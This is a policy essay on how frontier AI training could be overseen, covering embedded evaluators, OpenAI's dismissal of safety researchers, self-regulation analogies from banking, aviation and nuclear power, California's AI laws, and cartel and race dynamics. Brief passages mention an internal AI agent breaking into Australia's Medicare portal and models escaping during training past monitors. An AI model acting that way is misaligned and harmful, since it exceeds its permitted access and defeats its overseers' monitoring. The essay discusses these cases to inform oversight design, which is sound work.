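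Skilled people are scarce too. METR has taken part in every embedded investigation described here and now has work at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Many people who could do this work have worked for a developer or might be offered a job by one. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI. Companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators and restricting which jobs they may take afterwards, but such limits could shrink an already small pool of candidates.

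Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* also quotes Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who compares the arrangement to the bond-rating business before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for a favourable rating. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A common fund would end direct payment by developers, but without a legal right of entry, evaluators would still depend on developers for access and would have nothing to report if a developer refused to renew it.

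Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to speak to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was that he had warned that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his statement. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Balesni's account that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had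 leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It described a breach of trust and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz adds OpenAI's claim that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. He reports that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers.

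The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A developer can have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who passes on secrets, but it can also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext. OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, including continued work with outside evaluators. But it did not publicly identify the information it said they had mishandled, so their former colleagues cannot tell from the case what they may safely say to an evaluator.

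## Can the judgement be left to the firms or to private regulators?

Evaluators inside a developer depend on its goodwill. Several laws and proposals let the developer's own staff, or private specialists it pays, judge the risk, and have a public authority check their work. Food plants, banks, aircraft makers and nuclear operators have worked under such arrangements, with very mixed results.

### Rules about planning

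A regulator can prescribe what a firm must do, such as fit a filter to a chimney, or what it must achieve, such as keeping smoke below a set limit. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes a third option, in which the firm must study its own hazards and then write its safety plan. In some versions officials must approve the plan in advance. In others they only inspect the records later, or leave that to auditors.

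American meat inspectors used to inspect carcasses by sight and smell, which reveals little about bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring every meat and poultry plant to list the hazards at each stage of processing, identify the points where it could control them, and set a limit for each point. The plant must also monitor those points, keep records and decide in advance what to do if it exceeds a limit. It chooses the limits and methods itself and needs no prior approval, but inspectors can read its plan and records and take their own samples of the meat.

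Coglianese and Lazer expect this approach to work best when firms differ too widely for one measure to suit them all and when results are hard to monitor. Training clearly meets the second condition, because nobody can measure how dangerous a run is. It meets the first less clearly, because the few frontier developers use similar chips and methods. However, the methods change so fast that a prescribed measure could soon be out of date. For a training run with live internet access, a plan of this kind might treat the network gateway as the control point, allow no connections to unapproved servers, and commit the developer to stopping the run if it made one.

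The main attraction of letting developers write their own safety plans is that the people who know most about the risk make the decisions. They can look for cheaper precautions, and staff may take rules more seriously if their own company wrote them. But a plan doesn't change what the developer gains from a risky run, so the developer may write a weak plan or ignore a good one. In other industries, the results depended heavily on whether officials had a test that could catch careless firms, as they can catch a careless meat plant by testing the meat.

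### Pollution plans and banks' risk models

The best evidence in favour of compulsory planning comes from the regulation of toxic chemicals. In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing toxic risks. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare plants under these laws with other plants. Those that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. Her results are usually summarised as an extra reduction of about 30% that wore off after roughly six years. One plausible reason is that plants first find changes that also save them money, such as using less of an expensive solvent, and then run out of them.

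The plants reported their own releases, so Bennear examined whether they had begun to report fewer chemicals. Officials could visit a factory and sample its releases, but they did not do this routinely. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private-Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese warns against overstating what planning can do, because it doesn't always change a firm's performance much.

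Banks had much more to gain from a flattering estimate. The international Basel II rules, which Germany applied from 2007, let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. The safer a loan looked, the less capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) the bank had to hold against it. If the standard rule required €8 million of capital for a €100 million loan, a model that halved the loan's risk weight reduced this to €4 million. Supervisors had to approve each model before a bank could use it.

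German banks moved their loans to the new model-based system in stages, so Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig could compare loans under both systems within the same bank. In the 2016 version of *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, they found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the models predicted. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than loans under the standard rule, although banks held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk. In the version published in 2022, they also found that banks with more to gain from underreporting risk underreported it more.

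Bank supervisors could at least check a model's predictions by counting the defaults afterwards. If a model predicts that 100 of 10,000 loans will fail and 180 do, it is almost certainly wrong. A regulator of AI training would rarely have enough cases for such a check, and it could not count escapes that nobody noticed. Suppose a developer claims that an escape will go unnoticed in one run in 2,000, when the true figure is one in 100. If it does 30 runs a year, there is a 74% chance that a year will pass without an unnoticed escape, even though the risk is 20 times what the developer claimed.

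In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules on bank capital, agreed that a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives, however safe the bank's own models make its loans look. The bank still uses its own knowledge, but a crude public rule limits how much it can gain from being optimistic. An equivalent for AI would be a short list of precautions that no developer's risk assessment could waive.

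### Boeing and the nuclear operators

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees do part of its certification work. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had roughly 45 staff. Boeing paid these employees and decided their promotions.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Investigators for a House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this result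 and did not pass it on. They also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

The FAA had its own engineers and test pilots and the legal power to examine any part of the design, but it didn't look closely at MCAS because Boeing's account made the software seem minor. A training authority that relied on safety cases would face the same danger, since the developer's description of a run would determine which parts the authority examined. Air safety had improved for decades under delegation, so the MAX doesn't show that delegation always fails. Congress kept the system in 2020 but gave the FAA more say over who acts on its behalf and made it illegal for managers to interfere with those people. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing sign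 off each new MAX before delivery.

American nuclear power has the most encouraging record of an industry policing itself. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other plants, spend about two weeks at each plant roughly every two years and grade it. The public doesn't see the grades, but chief executives hear how their rivals did, and a poor grade raises a plant's insurance premium. Owners can't realistically leave, because the industry's mutual insurer requires membership, and INPO has no more lenient competitor for them to hire. They also have a strong reason to want one another's plants inspected strictly, since one bad accident could close them all.

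Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO was not solely responsible, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) imposed many new requirements over the same period. The NRC also keeps resident inspectors, normally at least two, at every site, and they can enter the control room and read the records at any time.

INPO's criticism of the management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania went on for years but achieved little until the government acted. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO's president then took his complaints to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. Resident inspectors can fail too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving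 only its thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC's inspectors had noticed in time.

### California's published safety plans

California's SB 53 applies management-based regulation to frontier AI. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them and who inside the company is responsible. The law also protects whistleblowers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, bills and laws in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts are converging on the same basic duty.

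The developer decides what the framework contains. *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), on Stanford Law School's website, scored the law against ten principles of AI governance, found only partial or vague alignment, and described it as foundational but limited. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. In the earlier example of a run on 100,000 chips, the chips alone cost that much every four hours. Early drafts would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions directly. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that in the final version a state department can only recommend changes, which take effect if the legislature adopts them. That process is slow for an industry in which new models appear within months.

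In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law's logic as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government the means to verify their claims. They regard the law as a critical first step, mainly because it produces evidence for later laws. But they still treat basic questions as open, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort reported incidents. They also find that California needs a stronger supply of evaluators and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

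The policy has therefore moved faster on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any developer's framework has changed how it trains a model. Some of the people who know the system best have also gone to work for developers or the state since working on the report. Its notes on contributors list one who has gone to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California agency that receives incident reports.

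By November 2026, California's own advisers wanted much more than published plans. Under the proposals reported in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set minimum standards instead of leaving them to the companies, and independent testers would check models at every stage, including training. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build its own successors. These are only recommendations, but they would hold the developers' own plans to a public minimum, much as the Basel Committee did for banks.

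The federal government has taken the opposite approach. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is 308 words long, according to KSL's *AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry to police itself*. Companies are to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own work. Associated Press reported that the accord also provides for an outside auditor and a board committee, but the document is voluntary and the administration had not explained how it would work. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, said that it was "no substitute for hard law". Unlike every older arrangement described above, the accord gives officials no right to inspect the firms or their products.

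### Who hires the auditor

Illinois's SB 315 adds an outside check to the published plan by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. But *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a requirement that the developer hire the auditor, which makes the developer the auditor's customer.

California has started by regulating the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From January 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They can't review their own earlier work or accept a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't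 assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company being audited. SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations" with state credentials.

Neither law requires developers to be audited, although an audit may help them in a lawsuit. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered agencies to bring forward some of the deadlines by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies. The independence rules are sensible and would prevent the crudest conflicts of interest. But an auditor with no shares in a developer and no former colleagues there may still want the developer to hire it again.

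An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, shows how much this can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) covers 473 plants over two years. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements found that 59% did. For about half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, rechecked some of their readings and later paid them more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution.

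The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect was due to the common pool. It also depended on rechecks by a second team, and remeasuring particulates from a chimney is far easier than repeating an assessment of a training run. Still, it is strong evidence against letting developers choose and pay their own auditors. Anthropic has endorsed pooled payment, yet Ramzanali and Lenhart report that a leaked draft of its federal bill would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

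Jefferson Public Radio reports that over 200 researchers and evaluators have asked developers to work with several evaluation groups at once and leave them full editorial control. Each group would then worry less about losing access, since the others might expose whatever it left out. In the same article, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an audit only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for the auditor to win support for deeper changes.

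### Markets for private regulators

Some proposals would give private bodies more of the regulator's job, including writing the rules. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators that it believes can deliver them. Each AI company must choose and pay one of these regulators, but can switch to another. The regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors its clients and penalises violations. The government monitors the results and can withdraw a regulator's licence.

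Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will produce better methods of regulation, including some that use AI. A private regulator could also pay salaries that a government agency can't. But the scheme depends on the government first setting a measurable target. For self-driving cars, this could be a maximum number of serious crashes per million miles, and a lax regulator would soon miss it. There is no comparable number for the risk of a training run, so a developer can compare private regulators by price and convenience while the government has little idea which of them is any good. Hadfield was among the experts who advised California on its November recommendations, under which the state itself would set the minimum standards.

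Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adapts the idea. Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, would make participation voluntary and attract developers with a legal benefit. His scheme works as follows:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private bodies with technical and legal credibility and proven independence from the industry.
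2. Each body publishes security and safety standards. A developer that opts in submits to an audit once a year and receives a certificate if it meets them.
3. Victims can't then sue the developer for harm that other people cause by misusing its model, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. The private body can withdraw this protection from a developer that breaks the standards.
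5. The commission reviews each private body periodically and can revoke its licence for negligence, such as ignoring violations. Every developer that the body had certified then loses its protection.

Ball responds to the worry that developers will flock to the most lenient certifier by arguing that a careful company should avoid sharing a certifier with careless ones. If one of them has an accident, the certifier could lose its licence and the careful company its legal protection. This makes clever use of what companies know about one another, but it works only if they think revocation is likely enough. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $50 million a year and legal protection is worth $1 billion to it. The developer should still choose the lenient certifier unless doing so raises its yearly chance of losing protection by at least five percentage points. A commission might also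 hesitate to revoke a licence if that would expose several large companies to lawsuits.

The proposal has a further weakness when applied to training. It protects developers from liability when customers misuse their models, but Ball deliberately keeps developers liable for what the models themselves do, for instance if one escapes during a test. That limit is sensible, but it means the reward for joining has little to do with harm during training. A private body could still require careful training for its certificate. Developers would then be taking expensive precautions in return for protection against a different danger, and a competing body could attract them by requiring less. An annual audit is also infrequent for a process in which the model changes every day.

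Ball expects a specialised private body to know more than a government agency, though less than the developer. He accepts that many of its staff would come from the industry, and suggests making them sell their shares or limiting how many of them are hired. He says lawmakers could later judge private bodies by results, such as the number of damaging incidents involving their clients' models. This would provide the measurable target that regulatory markets need, but only for harms that happen often enough to be counted.

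### An industry body modelled on FINRA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a single private body instead of a market. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers and is funded by them and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis says the industry should provide most of the money, and enough to hire first-rate specialists and run large tests.

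The body would first choose benchmarks and treat any model that scores above certain thresholds as a frontier model. Developers of these models would voluntarily submit them up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. It would design the first tests with the developers' help, but later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved reliable, no frontier model could go on sale in the United States without passing. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

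Hassabis wants most of the board of his proposed AI watchdog to be independent and hoped to have it running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). An Economist leader republished by Mint makes a similar case for industry bodies under government oversight, on the grounds that evaluating a model is a technical problem and the private sector has more of the expertise. Under the leader's proposal, elected politicians would decide how much risk to accept.

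The proposal attracted wide support, including from David Sacks, who usually opposes AI regulation. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites a Bloomberg report that the administration was considering a version under the SEC. He also reports complaints about FINRA. A former head of enforcement there said its fines were so low that some large brokers found it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted" but didn't use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, though SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises securities litigation firms.

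Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because it enforces securities laws that Congress passed and because the SEC supervises it. An AI body would have no such law to enforce. The advocacy group Better Markets, which they quote, sees little evidence that FINRA has policed brokers adequately even under SEC supervision, and expects an AI version with no government agency supervising it to be weaker still. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wants a precise timetable for making it compulsory, along with independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

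| Arrangement | Who pays the checker | Who can drop it | Can a developer pick another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | All reactor owners | No single owner | No |
| Illinois audits | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| California's verification organisations | The developer, by contract | The developer; the state controls the credential | Yes, or have none |
| Regulatory markets | The developer | The developer, by switching; the government, by ending the licence | Yes, but it must have one |
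| Ball's private bodies | Presumably the developer | The developer, by leaving; the commission, by ending the licence | Yes, or have none |
| Hassabis's industry body | Mostly the industry as a whole | Any developer, while the scheme is voluntary | No |

On these tests, Hassabis's body would be better protected than a market of private regulators, provided that it became compulsory. Developers would fund it collectively and couldn't choose another regulator, as with INPO. But they might gain influence over that single body. In a market, a good private regulator can expose the failings of a bad one, but only if somebody outside can tell the difference, and the companies choosing between them may prefer the bad one.

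INPO's success may also be hard to repeat. For most of INPO's history, reactor owners sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by telling one another about their mistakes. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an honest account of a failed training run could help a rival. INPO works alongside government inspectors who can shut a plant, whereas the body Hassabis proposes would at first have no legal power.

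The greater problem for regulating training is that the body would see models too late, if at all. It would receive a model up to 30 days before release, after most training decisions have been made. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was internal, so a body that tests models before release might never have seen it. Hassabis's clause about coordinating a slowdown concerns training, but to use it, the body would need to know what developers were doing long before they submitted a model.

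## Does it help or hurt that only a few firms train frontier models?

Any supervisor of frontier training, whether a government agency or an industry body, will have very few companies to watch. That makes the job smaller and lets the supervisor compare one company with another. But the supervisor will also depend on those few companies for most of what it knows. Companies that agree to slow down together may also look like a cartel.

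### How concentrated frontier training is

Estimates of the number of frontier developers range from two to ten, because people draw the line in different places. In a post of 13 September 2026, which Townhall (2026) reprints, the Trump adviser David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that they had a duopoly by market share, revenue growth and model capability, but he gave no figures. The AI Futures Project's worked example has three frontier companies. Five model developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord, along with the chipmaker Nvidia. Ball and Ramakrishnan gave a range of five to ten.

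Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares in per cent. Two equal firms score 5,000, five score 2,000 and ten score 1,000. The 2023 American merger guidelines call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated, so five equal developers would be just over the threshold and ten well under it. But market share is a poor guide to training, because models can be used internally without being sold, as was the case with the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

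The time between one developer and the next is more useful to a regulator. Amodei says that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Many of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That gap may have changed since then. Sacks says Anthropic and OpenAI claim that their lead is widening because their models now help to build the next ones. If Epoch AI's estimate still holds, a company outside the frontier can reach today's level within about a year.

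### Few sites and shared know-how

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at more than 50 American sites. A training regulator would need only 80 experts to put ten inside each of eight developers. Hiring them would be hard because there are very few qualified evaluators, but having so few developers makes such close supervision more feasible than it would be with thousands of software companies, which no government could watch this closely.

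Staff who change employers also carry know-how between developers. Amodei worked at OpenAI before he helped to found Anthropic, and California law makes most non-compete agreements unenforceable. Since the companies use similar methods, a regulator that hires an engineer from one of them learns something about all of them. Some of this know-how will be out of date within a year or two, so the regulator would have to keep hiring.

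An official who has seen how several developers work can also test their excuses. Suppose one company claims that sealing a run properly would take three months and $50 million. If two of its rivals did it in three weeks for $6 million, the official can ask the company to explain the difference.

### Yardstick competition

In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985), the economist Andrei Shleifer turned such comparisons into a method of regulation. In his model, a regulator oversees several similar firms, each a monopoly in its own area, and doesn't know how far they could cut their costs. The regulator bases the price each firm may charge on the average costs of the others. A firm's own costs then don't affect its price, so it keeps whatever it saves.

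Suppose the government pays three developers to monitor their training runs to a fixed standard. Monitoring costs each of them $10 million per run. Each could reduce this to $6 million by spending $1 million on better software, but the regulator doesn't know that. If the regulator refunds each developer's actual costs, no developer has a reason to buy the software. If it instead pays each developer the average cost of the other two, the first to buy the software still receives $10 million and comes out $3 million ahead. The others have the same incentive. Once all three have bought it, each receives $6 million for monitoring and $1 million for the software, since the regulator refunds that at the others' average too. The public then pays $7 million per run instead of $10 million, without the regulator having to work out how far costs could fall.

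Some regulators compare firms in roughly this way. Since 1983, Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, has paid hospitals a set amount for each type of case, based on costs across many hospitals. The water regulator for England and Wales compares companies when it sets their prices. British law requires the competition authority to consider whether a merger of two water companies would make those comparisons harder.

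The method works less well when firms differ. Shleifer proposed adjusting for differences that the regulator can observe, such as hospital size. Statisticians can do that reliably with thousands of hospitals, but with five developers they can adjust for one or two differences at most. The leading developer also probably has the highest monitoring costs because its model is the most capable.

Collusion is a more basic problem. In the example, a developer's reported costs affect only what its rivals receive, so the developers can all gain by exaggerating together. If all three report $15 million while spending $6 million, each gains $9 million per run. An audit of the accounts might catch this, but it would not catch an agreement not to buy the software. In 1969 the US Justice Department similarly accused the big American carmakers of conspiring since 1953 not to compete in developing and fitting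 pollution controls, so that no company would show that the others could do better. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. Frontier developers will have plenty of chances to talk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quotes the White House accord's promise that its signatories will "meet regularly to establish standards".

Companies can also make the same mistake without any agreement. Comparing developers shows only which are worse than the others, so it won't reveal a flaw they all share, such as monitors that miss the same kind of escape. Similar technology may also affect how they behave. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms are more likely to rush out unsafe AI systems when their technologies are closely correlated.

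A regulator that ranked developers by reported incidents would also punish good monitoring, because a developer that watches its agents closely will find more break-ins than one that hardly looks. A better measure would be how quickly each developer notices a staged escape, which outside testers can arrange.

### Capture and bargaining power

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation usually serves the regulated industry. Companies want things only a government can give them, such as subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitutes and help with fixing prices, and they can offer politicians votes and money in return. Small groups do this best because each member has more at stake. If a rule transfers $1 billion a year from 250 million people to five developers, each developer gains $200 million and can easily afford lobbyists, while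 each person loses $4 and has little reason to fight the rule. One of Stigler's examples was the federal airline regulator, which had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

The same example shows the limits of his theory, because concentrated industries don't always get their way. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 although most of the large carriers objected, and later abolished the agency.

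AI developers also have influence as possible future employers of the officials who regulate them. An official who becomes an expert on training runs has perhaps eight potential private employers, all of which the agency regulates. The prospect of such a job need not make officials lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues reported in 2015 that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending the agency's targets had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show their skill. But those lawyers had many firms to choose from, while an AI specialist who offends two developers may lose about a quarter of the potential employers.

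Each developer can also use its voluntary disclosures to bargain. If Anthropic ended its arrangement with METR, outsiders would lose their closest view of frontier training, whereas a supervisor of 500 banks would lose little if one of them stopped answering voluntary questions. A legal right of entry would remove most of this bargaining power, though a company could still be slow or unhelpful. Economists who design menus of contracts for regulators also assume that the regulator can do without a firm that rejects every option, but a government may not want to lose one of its few suppliers of advanced AI.

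*Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, also argues that developers could become too big to fail as federal agencies come to rely on their models. The working paper *The AI investment race* warns that one firm's failure can spread, especially in a concentrated network. An official who wants to halt a large training run for three months would face pressure over all these concerns, including from investors.

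### When one mistake reaches every developer

A regulator with authority over every frontier developer can make a mistake that affects all of them. If it bans a harmless kind of training, no developer can keep using it and show what the others have lost.

When the risk is that a dangerous model escapes, requiring all developers to use the same monitoring system can be safer than letting each choose its own. Suppose any monitoring system has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would let a dangerous model escape. If the regulator makes five developers use the same system, there is a 10% chance that all five are exposed. If they choose five different systems with independent flaws, the chance that all five are exposed falls to one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is exposed rises to 41%. Variety is much better if society can survive one failure and learn from it. If a single escape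 could be catastrophic, the common system is safer, provided that it is as good as the systems the developers would have chosen.

### The cartel charge

Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for an antitrust waiver, which he said they wanted in order to form a cartel. If they didn't just slow down without one, he wrote, people would know that this was another bid for regulatory capture or an election-season ploy. He also objected to letting METR, which he considers too close to Anthropic, police competitors that weren't even at the frontier.

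The American Conservative gives reasons for the suspicion. Small companies would struggle to meet rules that Anthropic could easily afford to follow. The large developers are losing money on training, and a joint slowdown would let them spend less without fear that a rival would overtake them. The magazine likens Amodei's wish to verify every company's safety practices to the railways' support for published freight rates, which made it easy to catch cartel members that secretly offered discounts. It also cites the National Recovery Administration of the 1930s, which helped American industries coordinate.

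The argument about spending is the strongest of these. A joint slowdown resembles a cartel because rivals stop competing on something expensive and customers wait longer for better models. The entry argument is weaker, since Anthropic's framework exempts developers with less than $500 million in AI revenue, although the rules would begin to apply just as a newcomer became a serious competitor. The railway comparison is correct but limited. Any agreement among rivals needs some way to catch cheats, whether it helps or harms the public, but price-fixing gives outsiders nothing, while a slower and safer training run reduces the harm they may suffer. Gan suggests that antitrust policy should separate standards for research pace and safety from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

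Amodei requested a waiver only for certain safety conversations. He prefers a law to a private agreement because a law also binds companies that don't want to cooperate. At Davos in January 2026, he and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they would favour slowing down or pausing if everyone else did, but Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Anthropic later decided to delay a training run, which is roughly what Sacks told it to do, though on a small scale.

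Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is for the two companies to agree not to build it. Antitrust law exists to prevent agreements like this, in which the two leading competitors decide not to develop a product. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

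The Justice Department's general guidance is more permissive about joint research. Gan explains that the department judges qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting under a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the damage to competition. The statute behind this guidance would help developers that wanted to build a safety test together. It would do little for a pact to slow down, because it excludes most agreements that restrict a member's other research, and its protection for standard-setting bodies doesn't extend to the companies that take part. Developers could use an existing procedure, which needs no waiver, to describe a specific plan to the department and ask whether it would sue. They can also lobby jointly for a legal limit without breaking antitrust rules, and if Congress set one, there would be no private agreement to challenge.

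### Whether a few rivals can restrain themselves

Sacks assumes that the leaders could slow down alone without losing too much. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less careful one, and that there is limited evidence on whether voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government intervention. Each firm chooses its speed, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In what the paper calls pacing, the leader stops at a certain distance ahead of safety and waits. If the firms are level, both wait. When the risk is high, pacing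 is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't, and when it is low, the reverse is true. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

The firms in this model ignore harm to everyone else, so a risk that the public would find intolerable may still be too low to stop them. Secrecy also makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a hidden lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper about firms that can stop only once and for good, finds that both firms may keep going until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels slowly enough, or if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Besides informing the public, embedded evaluators could therefore help rivals trust each other, if the evaluators are allowed to report that a run has stopped.

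Gan estimates that one developer limiting its research alone would reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than a common limit would. In a scenario with three developers and a 75% chance of catastrophe if all of them race, a common limit reduces the chance to 6%. If only one developer adopts the limit, its rivals slow down somewhat and the chance falls to 57%. Gan assumes the 75% figure, which comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, but the comparison is still informative.

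### Would more developers make the race riskier?

Competition usually helps customers, but Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) argue in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that it can be harmful in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In their model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, which is worth a great deal. Safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and the risk of disaster rises.

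A much simpler race shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's spending on speed, and the chance that its model is safe equals the share of its own budget that it spends on safety. A firm earns the prize only if it wins with a safe model. Moving a dollar from safety to speed raises its chance of winning at its rivals' expense. Those rivals together hold half the chance of winning when there are two equal firms and four-fifths when there are five, so speed is more tempting in the larger field. With *N* equal firms, each spends *N*/(2*N* − 1) of its budget on safety, which is 67% for two firms and 56% for five.

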